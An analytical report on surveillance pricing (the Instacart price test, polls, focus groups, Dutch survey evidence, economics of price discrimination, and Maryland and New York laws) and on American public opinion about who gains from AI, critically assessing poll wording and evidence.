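Supermarkets already build detailed profiles of their customers. Kroger, a large American chain, infers its loyalty-card holders' gender, age, income and household size, whether they have a cat or a dog, and how interested they are in going on a cruise, according to Consumer Reports' *Surveillance Pricing* (2026). Online, companies can also record whether a cursor hovers over the "buy" button and infer a shopper's mood or likely eligibility for food assistance, according to *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026), Senate testimony by the head of Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns for a ban. FTC staff have warned that such inferences can affect which products people see as well as the prices.

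To set a personal price, a company must estimate the customer's willingness to pay, the most she would give for the product at that moment. This differs from what she can afford. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) notes that it also depends on how badly she needs the product, so a poor customer may have a high willingness to pay for medicine.

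People may not realise which data can affect a price. In an experiment described in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), participants answered survey questions knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set the price of a lottery ticket. One group answered questions about risk and another about films. The risk group's answers differed significantly from those used to build the model on seven of ten questions, while the film group's differed on only two. Participants seem to have hidden their true answers mainly when the questions looked relevant to the price.

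Algorithms can set prices without using personal data. Testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) distinguishes dynamic pricing, in which sellers adjust prices in real time, from surveillance pricing, which relies on data about consumers' behaviour collected without their informed consent. With dynamic pricing, a shop's software might raise the price of a tub of ice cream from $5 in the morning to $6 on a hot afternoon for everyone. If the shop used surveillance pricing, two neighbours who opened its app at the same moment might see different prices, with $6 shown to the one who has bought the brand every week for a year and $5 to the one who has only ever bought it on sale.

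The shop might also show each customer either $5 or $6 at random, to find out how many still buy at the higher price. The neighbours couldn't tell this price test from surveillance pricing by comparing their screens. An investigator would need many shoppers and some information about each.

### The Instacart price test

*Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, describes a test of prices on Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. The think tank ran the test with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five sessions, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Everyone in a session put the same 18 to 20 items in a basket for collection at about the same time, and sent in screenshots without buying anything. The researchers could use the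 records of 193 people.

Of the items, 74% had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the widest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, because some items had only one price and few shoppers saw a high price for everything.

The think tank Groundwork Collaborative made headlines with a figure of $1,200 a year. It took 7% of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries annually, and rounded the result down from about $1,220. But the totals it lists for the five baskets differ by 4% to 8% from cheapest to most expensive, so the 7% must be the gap between the highest and lowest totals. One family would pay $1,200 more than another only if it got the most expensive basket all year while the other got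 the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random and changed the groups often, most of the difference would even out.

The test also doesn't show that customers paid more overall. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers for $4.89, 22% for $4.69, 8% for $4.31 and 8% for $3.99, an average of about $4.73. If the normal price was $4.89, the experiment saved shoppers an average of 16 cents a box. If it was $3.99, the experiment cost them 74 cents. Instacart said most customers see the standard price, which for these crackers would be $4.89.

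The researchers found no sign that Instacart had used personal data to set the prices. Price differences by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart were small enough to be chance. Location is also an unlikely explanation, because people sitting together in a conference room saw the same kind of spread in prices as people logging in from around the country. The researchers had fewer than 40 usable records per store on average, so they could have missed a small effect, and they could not test the influence of data they didn't collect, such as browsing history. But the results fit Instacart's account that it assigned customers to prices at random.

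Two weeks after the findings came out, Instacart ended the tests. It said they had "missed the mark" for some customers but were never dynamic or surveillance pricing, and that families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. But shops and food brands can still test promotions and discounts through the app, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had earlier told the researchers that brands "may use behavioral data" to decide on these offers. A customer with a $1 discount on a $6 tub of ice cream pays the same as one who sees a price of $5, so shoppers who see the same price could still pay different amounts.

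The investigation that did most to set off the American campaign against surveillance pricing found random price differences. There is less evidence of prices tailored to individuals. Smalley writes that many people believe grocery stores, airlines and ride-sharing companies use surveillance pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited. Most of the cases Owens lists are personalised prices based on one or two facts about a customer, which don't require a detailed profile. For example, booking websites listed a New York hotel room at more than $800 for people browsing from San Francisco and $318 for people in Kansas City, and the dating app Tinder charged customers over 30 more than younger customers for a subscription.

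### The polls and their sponsors

Large majorities of Americans oppose personalised prices in polls, though campaigners paid for most of those polls. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), a poll with the progressive firm Data for Progress, 76% supported efforts to end the practice and 80% agreed that every customer should pay the same price for the same item. The second statement is easy to agree with by default, but taken literally it would also rule out student discounts, which many people like.

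The same poll found that 72% would accept smaller discounts on average if it meant all customers were offered the same price. Owens described this result to the Senate as a choice between smaller discounts and giving up personal data for pricing. That is a different choice, because someone could want equal prices without minding how much the shop knows about them.

The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union of grocery workers, commissioned a poll from GBAO Strategies. Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels* reports that 68% worried that surveillance pricing would raise prices, 20% thought it would leave them unchanged and 5% thought it would lower them. These look like answers to one question about what people expect, so the 68% may reflect predictions more than worry.

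GBAO also told people that some grocery stores were replacing paper price tags with digital ones, and asked whether this was likely to increase or decrease prices. The question was fairly neutral and digital price tags sound harmless, but 65% said increase and 3% said decrease. This is close to the result for the question that used the word "surveillance", which suggests that the word was not causing the pessimism. Americans may simply expect shops to use any new technology to charge more. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 56% said that big corporations were raising prices unfairly and that the government should step in with stronger price controls, while 22% preferred to leave prices to the market.

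Talker Research, which has no obvious stake in the issue, found less hostility when it surveyed 2,000 Americans online in December 2025. Asked about online retailers using their personal data "to set different prices for different shoppers", 62% were concerned (29% very and 33% somewhat), 28% were neither concerned nor unconcerned, and 10% were unconcerned. Personalised pricing was less fair than fixed pricing according to 37%, more fair according to 30%, and about the same according to 33%. The word "personalised" may have made people think of discounts, but the answers would also split almost evenly if many respondents had no view and picked one at random.

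In a Talker Research survey, 66% said they would stop shopping with a retailer that charged them more than someone else because of their data. People may be unsure what to think of personalised prices in general, but they are much surer that they don't want to pay more because of them.

### Three focus groups

Lake Research Partners, a Democratic polling firm, held three online focus groups in April 2026 for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power. One group was for women over 50, one for men over 50, and one for a mix of younger adults. The firm's *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports that some participants recognised dynamic pricing from flights, hotels and taxi apps, but almost nobody had heard of surveillance pricing. After a short explanation, participants called it "illegal", "discriminatory" and "manipulative",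 and many assumed it was already happening.

Participants were more upset by the combination of surveillance and higher prices than by either alone. Many, especially older participants, minded the tracking more than the higher prices. Others thought companies had already invaded their privacy completely, and objected mainly to their using the data to exploit people. One younger participant argued for uniform prices, saying "the price should be the price".

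Participants found personalised prices for medicine the most disturbing example. The grocery example confused them because they thought surveillance pricing happened only online. Many also confused the practice with inflation at first. When Lake Research Partners asked about prices that differ from person to person, these participants talked about petrol and rent going up for everyone. Polls may contain the same confusion, because a respondent who is angry about the cost of eggs has a reason to support a ban on anything that sounds likely to raise it, even if she doesn't understand the practice.

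A few participants thought they could benefit from personalised prices. One woman said she leaves items in her online basket for a day or two until an email arrives offering 12% off. Some of those who expected to outsmart the system decided on reflection that the pricing would still be unfair to others.

The moderators had made a hostile reaction more likely by discussing AI before surveillance pricing, and Lake Research Partners acknowledges that this influenced what people said next. The firm also tells its client that the term "surveillance pricing" anchors negative opinions, and calls the public's ignorance a "definition-setting opportunity". It asked participants to choose the two most damaging labels from a list of 12. "Exploitative pricing" and "privacy-invasive pricing" came first and second, while "opaque pricing" got no votes.

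The votes add up to 54, which implies 27 participants at two votes each. Three focus groups can't establish the conclusion in the American Economic Liberties Project's press release, *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (2026), that "Americans overwhelmingly oppose" surveillance pricing.

### Does loaded wording produce the opposition?

A Dutch study provides a check on the effect of loaded terms, which its researchers deliberately avoided. For *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) surveyed two representative samples of about 1,200 adults each in 2016. They told the first sample that web shops can adjust prices using data about a visitor, such as their country or the time of their visit, so two people may see different prices for the same product at the same time. More than 80% called this unacceptable and unfair to some degree, and over 72%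 leaned towards a ban.

American campaigners' polls found 76% and 78% in favour of ending or banning the practice, only a few points more. The surveys took place in different countries and ten years apart, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the wording. But the results do show that a large majority can object even when the question doesn't mention surveillance, corporate greed or AI. A survey experiment that gave the same description under the headings "surveillance pricing" and "personalised pricing" would isolate the effect of the name.

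Fewer people object when the seller presents the price as a discount. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked about a discount based on someone's online behaviour, the share who found it unacceptable fell to about 65%. Respondents answered almost the same whether the discount went to them or to other people, so envy can't be the whole explanation.

The second sample rated the acceptability of 15 real or invented practices on a seven-point scale. The table shows some of the net scores. Each is the percentage who found a practice acceptable or very acceptable minus the percentage who found it unacceptable or very unacceptable.

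| Practice | Net score |
| --- | --- |
| A supermarket gives loyalty-card holders a discount | +32 |
| Students get a discount | +27 |
| A market vendor charges people who look poor less | −22 |
| Holiday cottages cost more in the school holidays | −25 |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains, though plenty are left | −47 |
| An airline raises fares when a flight is almost full | −56 |
| A hotel website charges Apple users more | −75 |

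The use of personal data doesn't explain these scores by itself. Loyalty cards can collect a great deal of it and were the most popular practice on the list, while higher fares on full flights require none and were among the least popular. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (2025) found that 52% of 2,011 American shoppers disliked dynamic pricing. People tend to accept discounts for some customers but reject surcharges for others, although the two often have the same effect. They may also mind higher prices more when they can't avoid them, as when parents have to travel during school holidays. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that no single rule fits every case.

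On this evidence, hostile wording increases opposition that already exists. It probably has more influence on how strongly people feel, and on which practices they think they are rejecting, than on whether they object.

### The case for personalised prices

Many economists see advantages in price discrimination, which means charging people different prices for the same product. Suppose a tub of ice cream costs a shop $2 to supply, and three customers would pay at most $7, $5 and $3 for it. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it does best at $5, where it sells two tubs for a total profit of $6 and the third customer goes without. The table compares this with two kinds of personalised pricing. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

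| Pricing | Prices | Tubs sold | Shop's profit | Customers' total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One price | $5 for everyone | 2 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Discount for the third customer | $5, $5, $2.50 | 3 | $6.50 | $2.50 |
| Each customer's maximum | $7, $5, $3 | 3 | $9.00 | $0 |

If the shop gives the third customer a discount, she and the shop both gain and nobody else loses. If the shop charges everyone their maximum, it also sells three tubs, but it takes the entire benefit of the trade. Advocates of personalised pricing tend to think of the second row, and opponents of the third. Which row is more realistic depends on how much the shop knows and whether customers can easily buy elsewhere. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the effects on welfare are ambiguous in general, and that buyers with a high willingness to pay will probably lose.

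Some field evidence suggests that many customers gain from personalised prices. *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) cites two field experiments by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices benefited most customers and raised the seller's profits, though customers willing to pay the most paid substantially more. The seller was ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose paying customers are employers, so the result may not apply to families buying food. In another study the paper cites, airlines' use of private information about passengers helped holidaymakers at the expense of business travellers.

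Personalised prices can favour richer customers. In 2012 reporters found that Staples, an office supply chain, varied its online prices by customers' location and charged less in high-income areas. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this effect was unintended. Sellers offer lower prices to customers who would otherwise buy elsewhere, and people with a car and several shops nearby can shop around more easily than people without them.

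Even discounts that go to poorer customers meet resistance. Erlei and colleagues tested this in six online experiments with 3,951 participants. In the main design, richer customers received 100 coins a round and could buy a product that cost 100 coins and was worth 150 to them. Poorer customers received 50 coins and couldn't afford it. After two rounds, one of the two shops cut its price to 50 coins for poorer customers only. Richer customers still paid 100, but could pay 10 coins to switch to the other shop, which offered them the same product at the same price.

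A customer who cared only about money would have stayed, but in the first three experiments between 30% and 40% consistently avoided the shop with the discount. The researchers describe the choice with a simple model. Let *w* be what the purchase is worth, *c* the cost of leaving, *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ the prices for richer and poorer customers, and γ (gamma) how much each coin of difference between those prices bothers the richer customer. She gets *w* − *c* if she leaves and *w* − γ(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) if she stays, so she leaves when

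γ(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) > *c*

With a price gap of 50 coins and a cost of 10, that requires a γ above 0.2. In other words, each coin of someone else's discount would have to bother her more than a fifth as much as losing a coin of her own.

Many who left said that the shop had unfairly passed them over. It made no difference whether the experimenters had assigned incomes by luck or by performance in a task. When purchases could influence whether the discount continued, more of the richer customers paid to support it, but those who paid to avoid it still outnumbered them. However, ten coins were worth only 3 cents, and people who will spend that much to show disapproval may not drive to another supermarket.

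In the Dutch survey, acceptance of the 15 practices rose with income, although richer people have more reason to expect higher prices. This also suggests that people don't judge the practices only by what they themselves would pay.

### The laws in Maryland and New York

In 2026, Maryland became the first state to ban surveillance pricing in grocery stores, although activists told Gizmodo that the law has too many loopholes. New York started with a disclosure rule, which since November 2025 has required companies to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when they set prices this way. Groundwork Collaborative points out that shoppers can't learn from the notice which data the company used or whether the price went up or down.

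In June 2026 New York's legislature went further and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop companies from setting prices with data traceable to a person or their device and make them disclose dynamic pricing (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, when the New York City Council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Connecticut and Seattle have also passed bans, and New Jersey's governor signed one in July, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026).

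Both New York bills allow loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as students or teachers. Most people in the Dutch survey found such exemptions acceptable. But they could weaken a ban, because a shop that can't raise the price only for its most devoted customers may be able to raise it for everyone and send coupons to everyone else.

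## Who people think gains from AI

People who expect AI to lower their wages or raise the prices they pay often expect someone else to get that money. Perceived concentration of benefits is the belief that AI's gains go mainly to companies, executives and the wealthy. Pollsters often mix it with distrust of AI companies or with the belief that the whole economy is unfair, but people can hold any of these beliefs without the others. An investor may expect AI companies to make enormous profits and think they deserve them. A nurse may distrust OpenAI but expect patients to gain more from AI than anyone else. A retired miner may have thought the economy unfair for 40 years and have no opinion about AI.

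Beliefs about who gains from AI are easily confused with other attitudes to it. In a 2026 report on AI and affordability, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, used a heading that said Americans "are worried they won't reap the benefits" of AI. The questions under that heading were about whether AI smarter than humans would do harm, whether AI is advancing too fast, and whether people feel optimistic about it, and none was about who would benefit.

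### Expected winners and losers

Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) has the most direct evidence. In June 2026, the think tank and Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce. 51% thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. One in seven thought nobody would benefit. The remaining 29% or so presumably expected an even split or weren't sure.

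Groundwork Collaborative campaigns on economic inequality, so the result helps its case, but slightly slanted wording is unlikely to produce a ratio of more than eight to one. The question was only about AI at work, where employers decide how to use the savings. Customers, who might gain from lower prices, don't appear in the published results.

Workers' expectations also differed by education, income and race. Of those with a college degree, 46% thought AI would help them and improve their own job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Among workers earning less than $50,000, 10% expected AI to replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. The share was 12% among Black workers and 4% among white workers. Workers could have told Ipsos both that AI would improve their own job and that their employer would get most of the benefit.

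*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* groups respondents by their overall view of AI's economic effects. The largest group (37.5%) thought AI would replace workers' skills, lower employment and wages, raise prices, worsen quality and benefit only firms. Nearly as many (33.5%) thought it would complement workers' skills and benefit both firms and consumers in at least some ways, especially through better products. Another 12% doubted that AI would have much economic effect, and 17% were highly uncertain. The belief that only firms gain is therefore common, but people who hold it do not clearly outnumber those who expect consumers to gain too.

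On 10 March 2026, Blue Rose asked 2,716 people how far they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone. Of these, 36% trusted the statement (6% completely and 30% somewhat), and 56% distrusted it. In the same survey, only 26% trusted those leaders' assurances about job losses. Both questions named the same speakers, so the 10-point difference probably comes from the claims themselves. Americans seem to find it slightly easier to believe that everyone will gain something than that few people will lose their jobs.

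People also expect AI to do less damage to the economy than to employment. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), by Blue Rose Research and the climate coalition America Is All In, reports net scores for AI's expected impact of −9 on the US economy, −20 on people's local economy and −49 on the number of jobs in the country. Someone who expects jobs to disappear without similar harm to the economy must think the income will go somewhere other than to wages, but Blue Rose did not ask where.

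### Rich and poor

In Pew's 37-country survey, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to close it, especially in richer countries, according to TechSpot. Lippert describes the findings on inequality, like those on jobs, as pessimistic.

In the United States, 51% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June expected AI to increase the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Only 7% expected a decrease, 16% expected little difference, and 25% were not sure. The wording seems fair, since Pew varied the order of "increase" and "decrease" and offered both a neutral answer and "not sure" (Pew Research Center questionnaire, 2026).

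Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to expect a wider gap between countries (55% versus 47%), even though users are generally calmer about AI. Education may partly explain this, because graduates use chatbots more and were also more likely than other adults to expect a wider gap (62% versus 46%). Liking AI doesn't seem to make people expect its benefits to spread evenly.

People can also expect a wider gap without expecting the poor to lose. Suppose AI adds $10,000 a year to the income of a household on $200,000 and $1,000 to that of a household on $40,000. The gap grows by $9,000, but both households are better off. People who foresee this would give Pew the same answer as people who expect the poorer household to lose all its income. The answers show how people expect the gains to be divided, but not whether they expect to be worse off.

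### Trust in companies

Anthropic asked Americans whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. AI companies came last, as the table shows.

| Trusted to make decisions about AI | Percentage |
| --- | --- |
| Independent experts | 43 |
| Federal government | 20 |
| International bodies | 20 |
| State and local government | 19 |
| AI companies | 15 |

This result is more believable because Anthropic has no obvious reason to want it. But AI companies were only 4 or 5 points behind the various levels of government, and even independent experts fell short of a majority. Much of the apparent hostility to AI companies may be distrust of anyone with power over AI. We also can't learn much about money from this question. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most common top-three choices were legal liability for harm (47%) and prioritizing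 safety over growth (44%).

Gallup and Bentley University asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI but don't develop it. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, and trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024. Trust fell much more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

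Many people are far more generous when they judge companies by name. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked 4,655 people for their opinion of seven technology companies. The last column of the table leaves out people who hadn't heard enough about a company to give an opinion.

| Company | Favourable | Unfavourable | Hadn't heard enough | Favourable, among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
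| Google | 78 | 19 | 3 | 80 |
| Amazon | 76 | 21 | 3 | 78 |
| Facebook | 62 | 35 | 3 | 64 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Twitter/X | 32 | 48 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 13 | 79 | 38 |
| xAI | 11 | 33 | 56 | 25 |

Blue Rose's conclusion that Americans have concerns about AI companies specifically is only partly right, because Google and Amazon also develop AI. Americans have used Google's search engine and Amazon's deliveries for decades, whereas four in five hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to judge it. The two companies with the worst net ratings, X and xAI, both belong to Elon Musk, and some respondents were probably rating him.

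People can also like a company's services but distrust its plans. Blue Rose found that just 27% trusted technology companies a lot or somewhat to do the right thing in developing AI. If 78% like Google, at least half the country must like it without having that trust. The two figures may come from different samples, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much.

Blue Rose also reports that 69% agreed, and 17% disagreed, with a statement that "a small group" of private firms shouldn't control AI's development and use alone. It treats this as evidence that people fear elites will benefit at others' expense. But the statement was about who makes decisions, and someone could agree with it out of concern for safety without objecting to the profits. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have inflated the result, and few people would want "a small group" to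 decide anything important alone.

### A rigged economy

The belief that the economy is unfair is older than the current worry about AI. *Pew survey finds most Americans see too much economic inequality* (2026), a local news report, says that about six in ten adults see too much inequality, the same share as in 2019. But Fry (2026) reports in *Americans' Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It* that a growing share of the adults who see too much inequality think the economic system needs to be completely rebuilt.

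In December 2025, Blue Rose asked 6,265 people which of two descriptions of America came closer to their view. In one, things are "rigged for the elite", and only big corporations and the wealthy can get ahead. In the other, things are mostly fair, and anyone who works hard and plays by the rules can get ahead. Respondents favored the first description by 64% to 26%. Support for it was 88% among people who voted for Kamala Harris and 41% among people who voted for Donald Trump.

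Many people probably believe something between these two descriptions. A plumber may think that the rich get away with too much but that people can still get ahead by working hard. If she chooses "rigged", she counts as believing that only the wealthy can get ahead. In the same survey, Blue Rose let people tick any statements that were true of their financial situation, and 43% ticked one saying that the very wealthy seem to play by different rules. Fewer people endorsed this claim than the 64% who chose "rigged", even though it is milder. People often skip items in a long list, so 43% may be too low, but 64% is probably too high because the question forced a choice between two extremes.

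### Profits, taxes and the wording of a choice

Blue Rose's survey of 6,594 people on 11 March 2026 offered similar choices about AI policy. The table shortens the wording of the options.

| First option | % | Second option | % | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits | 58 | Help tech companies innovate and beat foreign rivals, even if they profit while eliminating US jobs | 20 | 22 |
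| Limit tech companies' profits from AI and make them pay for the jobs it eliminates | 55 | Let tech companies profit as much as the free market allows | 24 | 21 |
| Fund a programme for workers with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI | 49 | Fund it with a tax on people with more than $50 million | 27 | 25 |

The choice in the top row is lopsided because the stated downside of helping workers falls on technology companies, while the stated downside of helping companies falls on American workers. Respondents who want to help workers give up nothing themselves. If the wording had warned that limits on profits might delay new medicines or raise the price of chatbots, fewer might have chosen those limits. The first option also promised health care and new jobs, which many people would like whatever they think of AI companies. Still, 50% of Trump voters chose it and 24% chose the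 alternative, so its appeal is not limited to Democrats.

The question about limiting profits combined two policies, so respondents who wanted companies to compensate workers but did not want to cap profits had to accept both or neither. Blue Rose's funding question offered two taxes on the rich or on companies, without mentioning general taxation or the option of having no programme. People who disliked both taxes could only say they weren't sure. The 49% therefore shows which of the two taxes people preferred, but is weak evidence of how many would support either.

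The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, reported a 2026 poll on a similar theme. Working Families Power, which campaigns alongside the progressive Working Families Party, commissioned the poll and gave only the magazine the results. The pollsters contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. They defined "working-class" by income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether people had savings or other support to fall back on. This is better than the usual definition, which counts everyone without a degree.

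In that poll, 73% agreed that AI should serve workers and "not just make billionaires richer" while others fear for their jobs. This statement is about what AI *should* do, so people could agree with it whatever they expected to happen, and it is hard to reject without seeming to side with billionaires. The poll also found that 58% thought AI would hurt working-class families overall, which is a better guide to people's expectations. More than 80% wanted a share of any gains through higher pay, shorter working weeks or stronger benefits. The magazine's article doesn't give the full wording of these questions or say how the pollsters weighted the extra interviews, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than Pew's.

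Americans' views on cash payments also depend on what the payments are for. Only 17% of Blue Rose's respondents put direct payments first for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the firm concludes that the public doesn't want the government to "hand out checks". But Just Capital, a non-profit that polls the public on how companies should behave, reports in *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate. When it asked how to share that wealth, almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits.

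These results are compatible because the two surveys asked different questions. Blue Rose asked about people who had lost their jobs, and most respondents preferred new jobs for them to an allowance. Just Capital asked about a payment to everyone, including the respondent, which is more like a dividend than unemployment benefit. Among Democrats, 75% supported the payment, as did 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. The youngest respondents preferred public ownership stakes, shares in companies and spending on retraining or AI safety.

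Company leaders' plans give workers some reason to doubt that they will share in the gains. When Just Capital (2025) asked corporate leaders how they would distribute AI-related profits, they put research and development at 30%, shareholders at 28% and worker training at 15%. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* gives higher figures, with 72% of leaders prioritising research and 54% shareholders, which add up to more than 100%, so leaders could evidently choose more than one use. Research spending may benefit customers or create jobs later, but it doesn't raise workers' pay this year. Among the public, by contrast, 63% wanted companies to reinvest the gains in workers, as did 67% of institutional investors and analysts.

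### Does the belief cause the fear?

Pollsters have suggested that beliefs about inequality and fears about AI are linked, but they differ on which causes which. Blue Rose claims that low trust and populism are "supercharging" fears about elites who will benefit from AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes AI as feeding the belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Either or both could be right. Something else, such as a recent layoff, could also make people more suspicious of the rich and more afraid of AI.

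The timing counts against the simplest version of Blue Rose's claim. About as many Americans saw too much inequality in 2026 as in 2019, but concern about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026. Because the belief that there is too much inequality didn't spread, it can't have caused that rise alone. But it might have made people quicker to fear AI once ChatGPT appeared, and those who held it were increasingly likely to want a new economic system.

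Differences between the parties suggest that the effect, if there is one, is moderate. Harris voters were 47 points more likely than Trump voters to call America rigged. If that belief makes a person *d* points more likely to be worried about AI, and nothing else separates the parties, then

party gap in worry = 0.47 × *d*

In Pew's June survey, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI, which makes *d* about 15. Anthropic found that 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss, a 5-point gap that makes *d* about 11. Even with the higher *d*, if the 64% of Americans who call the country rigged all changed their minds, national concern would fall by about 10 points (0.64 × 15), from 52% to 42%. This rough estimate would be too low if Republicans had other reasons to worry about AI that offset some of the difference.

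Changes among young adults better fit a link between trust in businesses and views of AI's harm. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell by 10 percentage points, while the share who said AI does more harm than good rose by 11. But trouble finding work might have led a young person to change both answers.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people who thought only firms would benefit were more likely to favour taxing and regulating AI, and also restricting immigration. People who expected AI to complement workers' skills preferred to help workers adapt. The first group also expected lower wages, fewer jobs and higher prices. Any of these could explain why they wanted to slow AI down, so the separate effect of their belief about who profits remains unknown.

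Distrust of companies doesn't seem to explain much of the demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Trust in technology firms was not significantly related to support for regulation, but people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support it. Anthropic's heaviest users fit this pattern, since they trusted AI companies more than the public did but wanted government involvement just as much.

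Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The advantage of government oversight over company self-regulation was only about a quarter as large, and respondents had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. General distrust of companies would probably have produced a larger difference, especially at work. But none of the proposals specified who would profit, so the experiment can't test whether an unfair division of the gains matters to people.

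In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues studied fairness more directly, through an online experiment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. They examined whether information about the costs and benefits of automation changed how fair people thought a firm's decision to automate was, and whether it changed their support for government policies. The experiment does not isolate the effect of believing that owners keep the gains.

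Blue Rose's message tests suggest that resentment of the rich may not be the most powerful theme. Messages promising human oversight of important decisions and protection from AI scams raised support for a Democratic candidate for governor by 1.9 and 1.7 points respectively. Two messages attacking "Big Tech" raised it by 0.6 points each, and Blue Rose classes fairness and corruption among the less effective themes. Its other report found that populist messages about AI worked well, but the example it printed also guaranteed viewers a job, health care and a home. Voters may have liked those guarantees more than the attack on corporations. The two "Big Tech" messages were also about data centres and energy bills. All these tests measured votes, which can change without fear of AI changing.

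A better experiment would keep the job losses the same and change only who profits. Every respondent could read about an insurance company that uses AI to save $10 million a year and cuts 100 jobs. One group would read that the savings went to shareholders, another that customers got lower premiums, and another that the remaining staff got a pay rise. If the first group were more worried about AI than the others, or keener to tax it, the division of the gains would explain the difference. Adding versions with no job losses would show whether people object to shareholders profiting only when workers lose out. None of the experiments above did this, so the evidence that people fear AI because they think its benefits go to a few is still correlational.

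### What users already gain

The best argument against this belief is that millions of people already benefit from AI at little or no cost. A factory robot belongs to the factory's owner, but a shop assistant can use a free chatbot to dispute a bill or learn Spanish and keep the whole benefit. Most American chatbot users told Pew that chatbots made them more productive. People also hope for benefits that could reach almost anyone, such as cures for diseases, which 48% put among their top three hopes for AI in Anthropic's national survey.

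*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals in which access to ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. The paper also reports that AI helped less experienced and lower-skilled workers most, while highly skilled workers gained little speed and sometimes produced slightly worse work. This could narrow differences between workers, the opposite of what most people expect.

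The paper warns, however, that none of this means workers will receive the money. Suppose a freelance copywriter charges $60 for an article that takes two hours, or $30 an hour. With AI the same article takes 1.2 hours, so she earns $50 an hour. But her clients know about AI too. If competition forces her fee down to $36, she is back to $30 an hour, and her clients keep the other $24. They may pass it on to their customers or add it to their profits. She also needs more commissions to fill her week. An employee on a fixed salary may gain even less if her manager gives her more articles to write.

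How much of the gains from AI each side keeps depends on how hard companies must compete for customers and how much bargaining power workers have. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users fit this account. Entrepreneurs and other independent workers were more than three times as likely as employees of institutions to describe a real economic benefit, perhaps because they decide how to use the time they save.

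Data on wages and profits don't yet show who is gaining. The business magazine Fortune (2026) reads Wall Street research as showing that AI is holding down wage growth, especially for the lowest-paid workers in the most exposed jobs, and rewarding people who were already doing well. But it attributes high profit margins to companies that used AI as a cover for raising prices while keeping wages flat, and says AI had not made them more productive. If so, the profits are not evidence that owners are keeping the gains from higher productivity due to AI. Just Capital's newsletter cites a Reuters report that AI has had only a limited effect on wages and workers.

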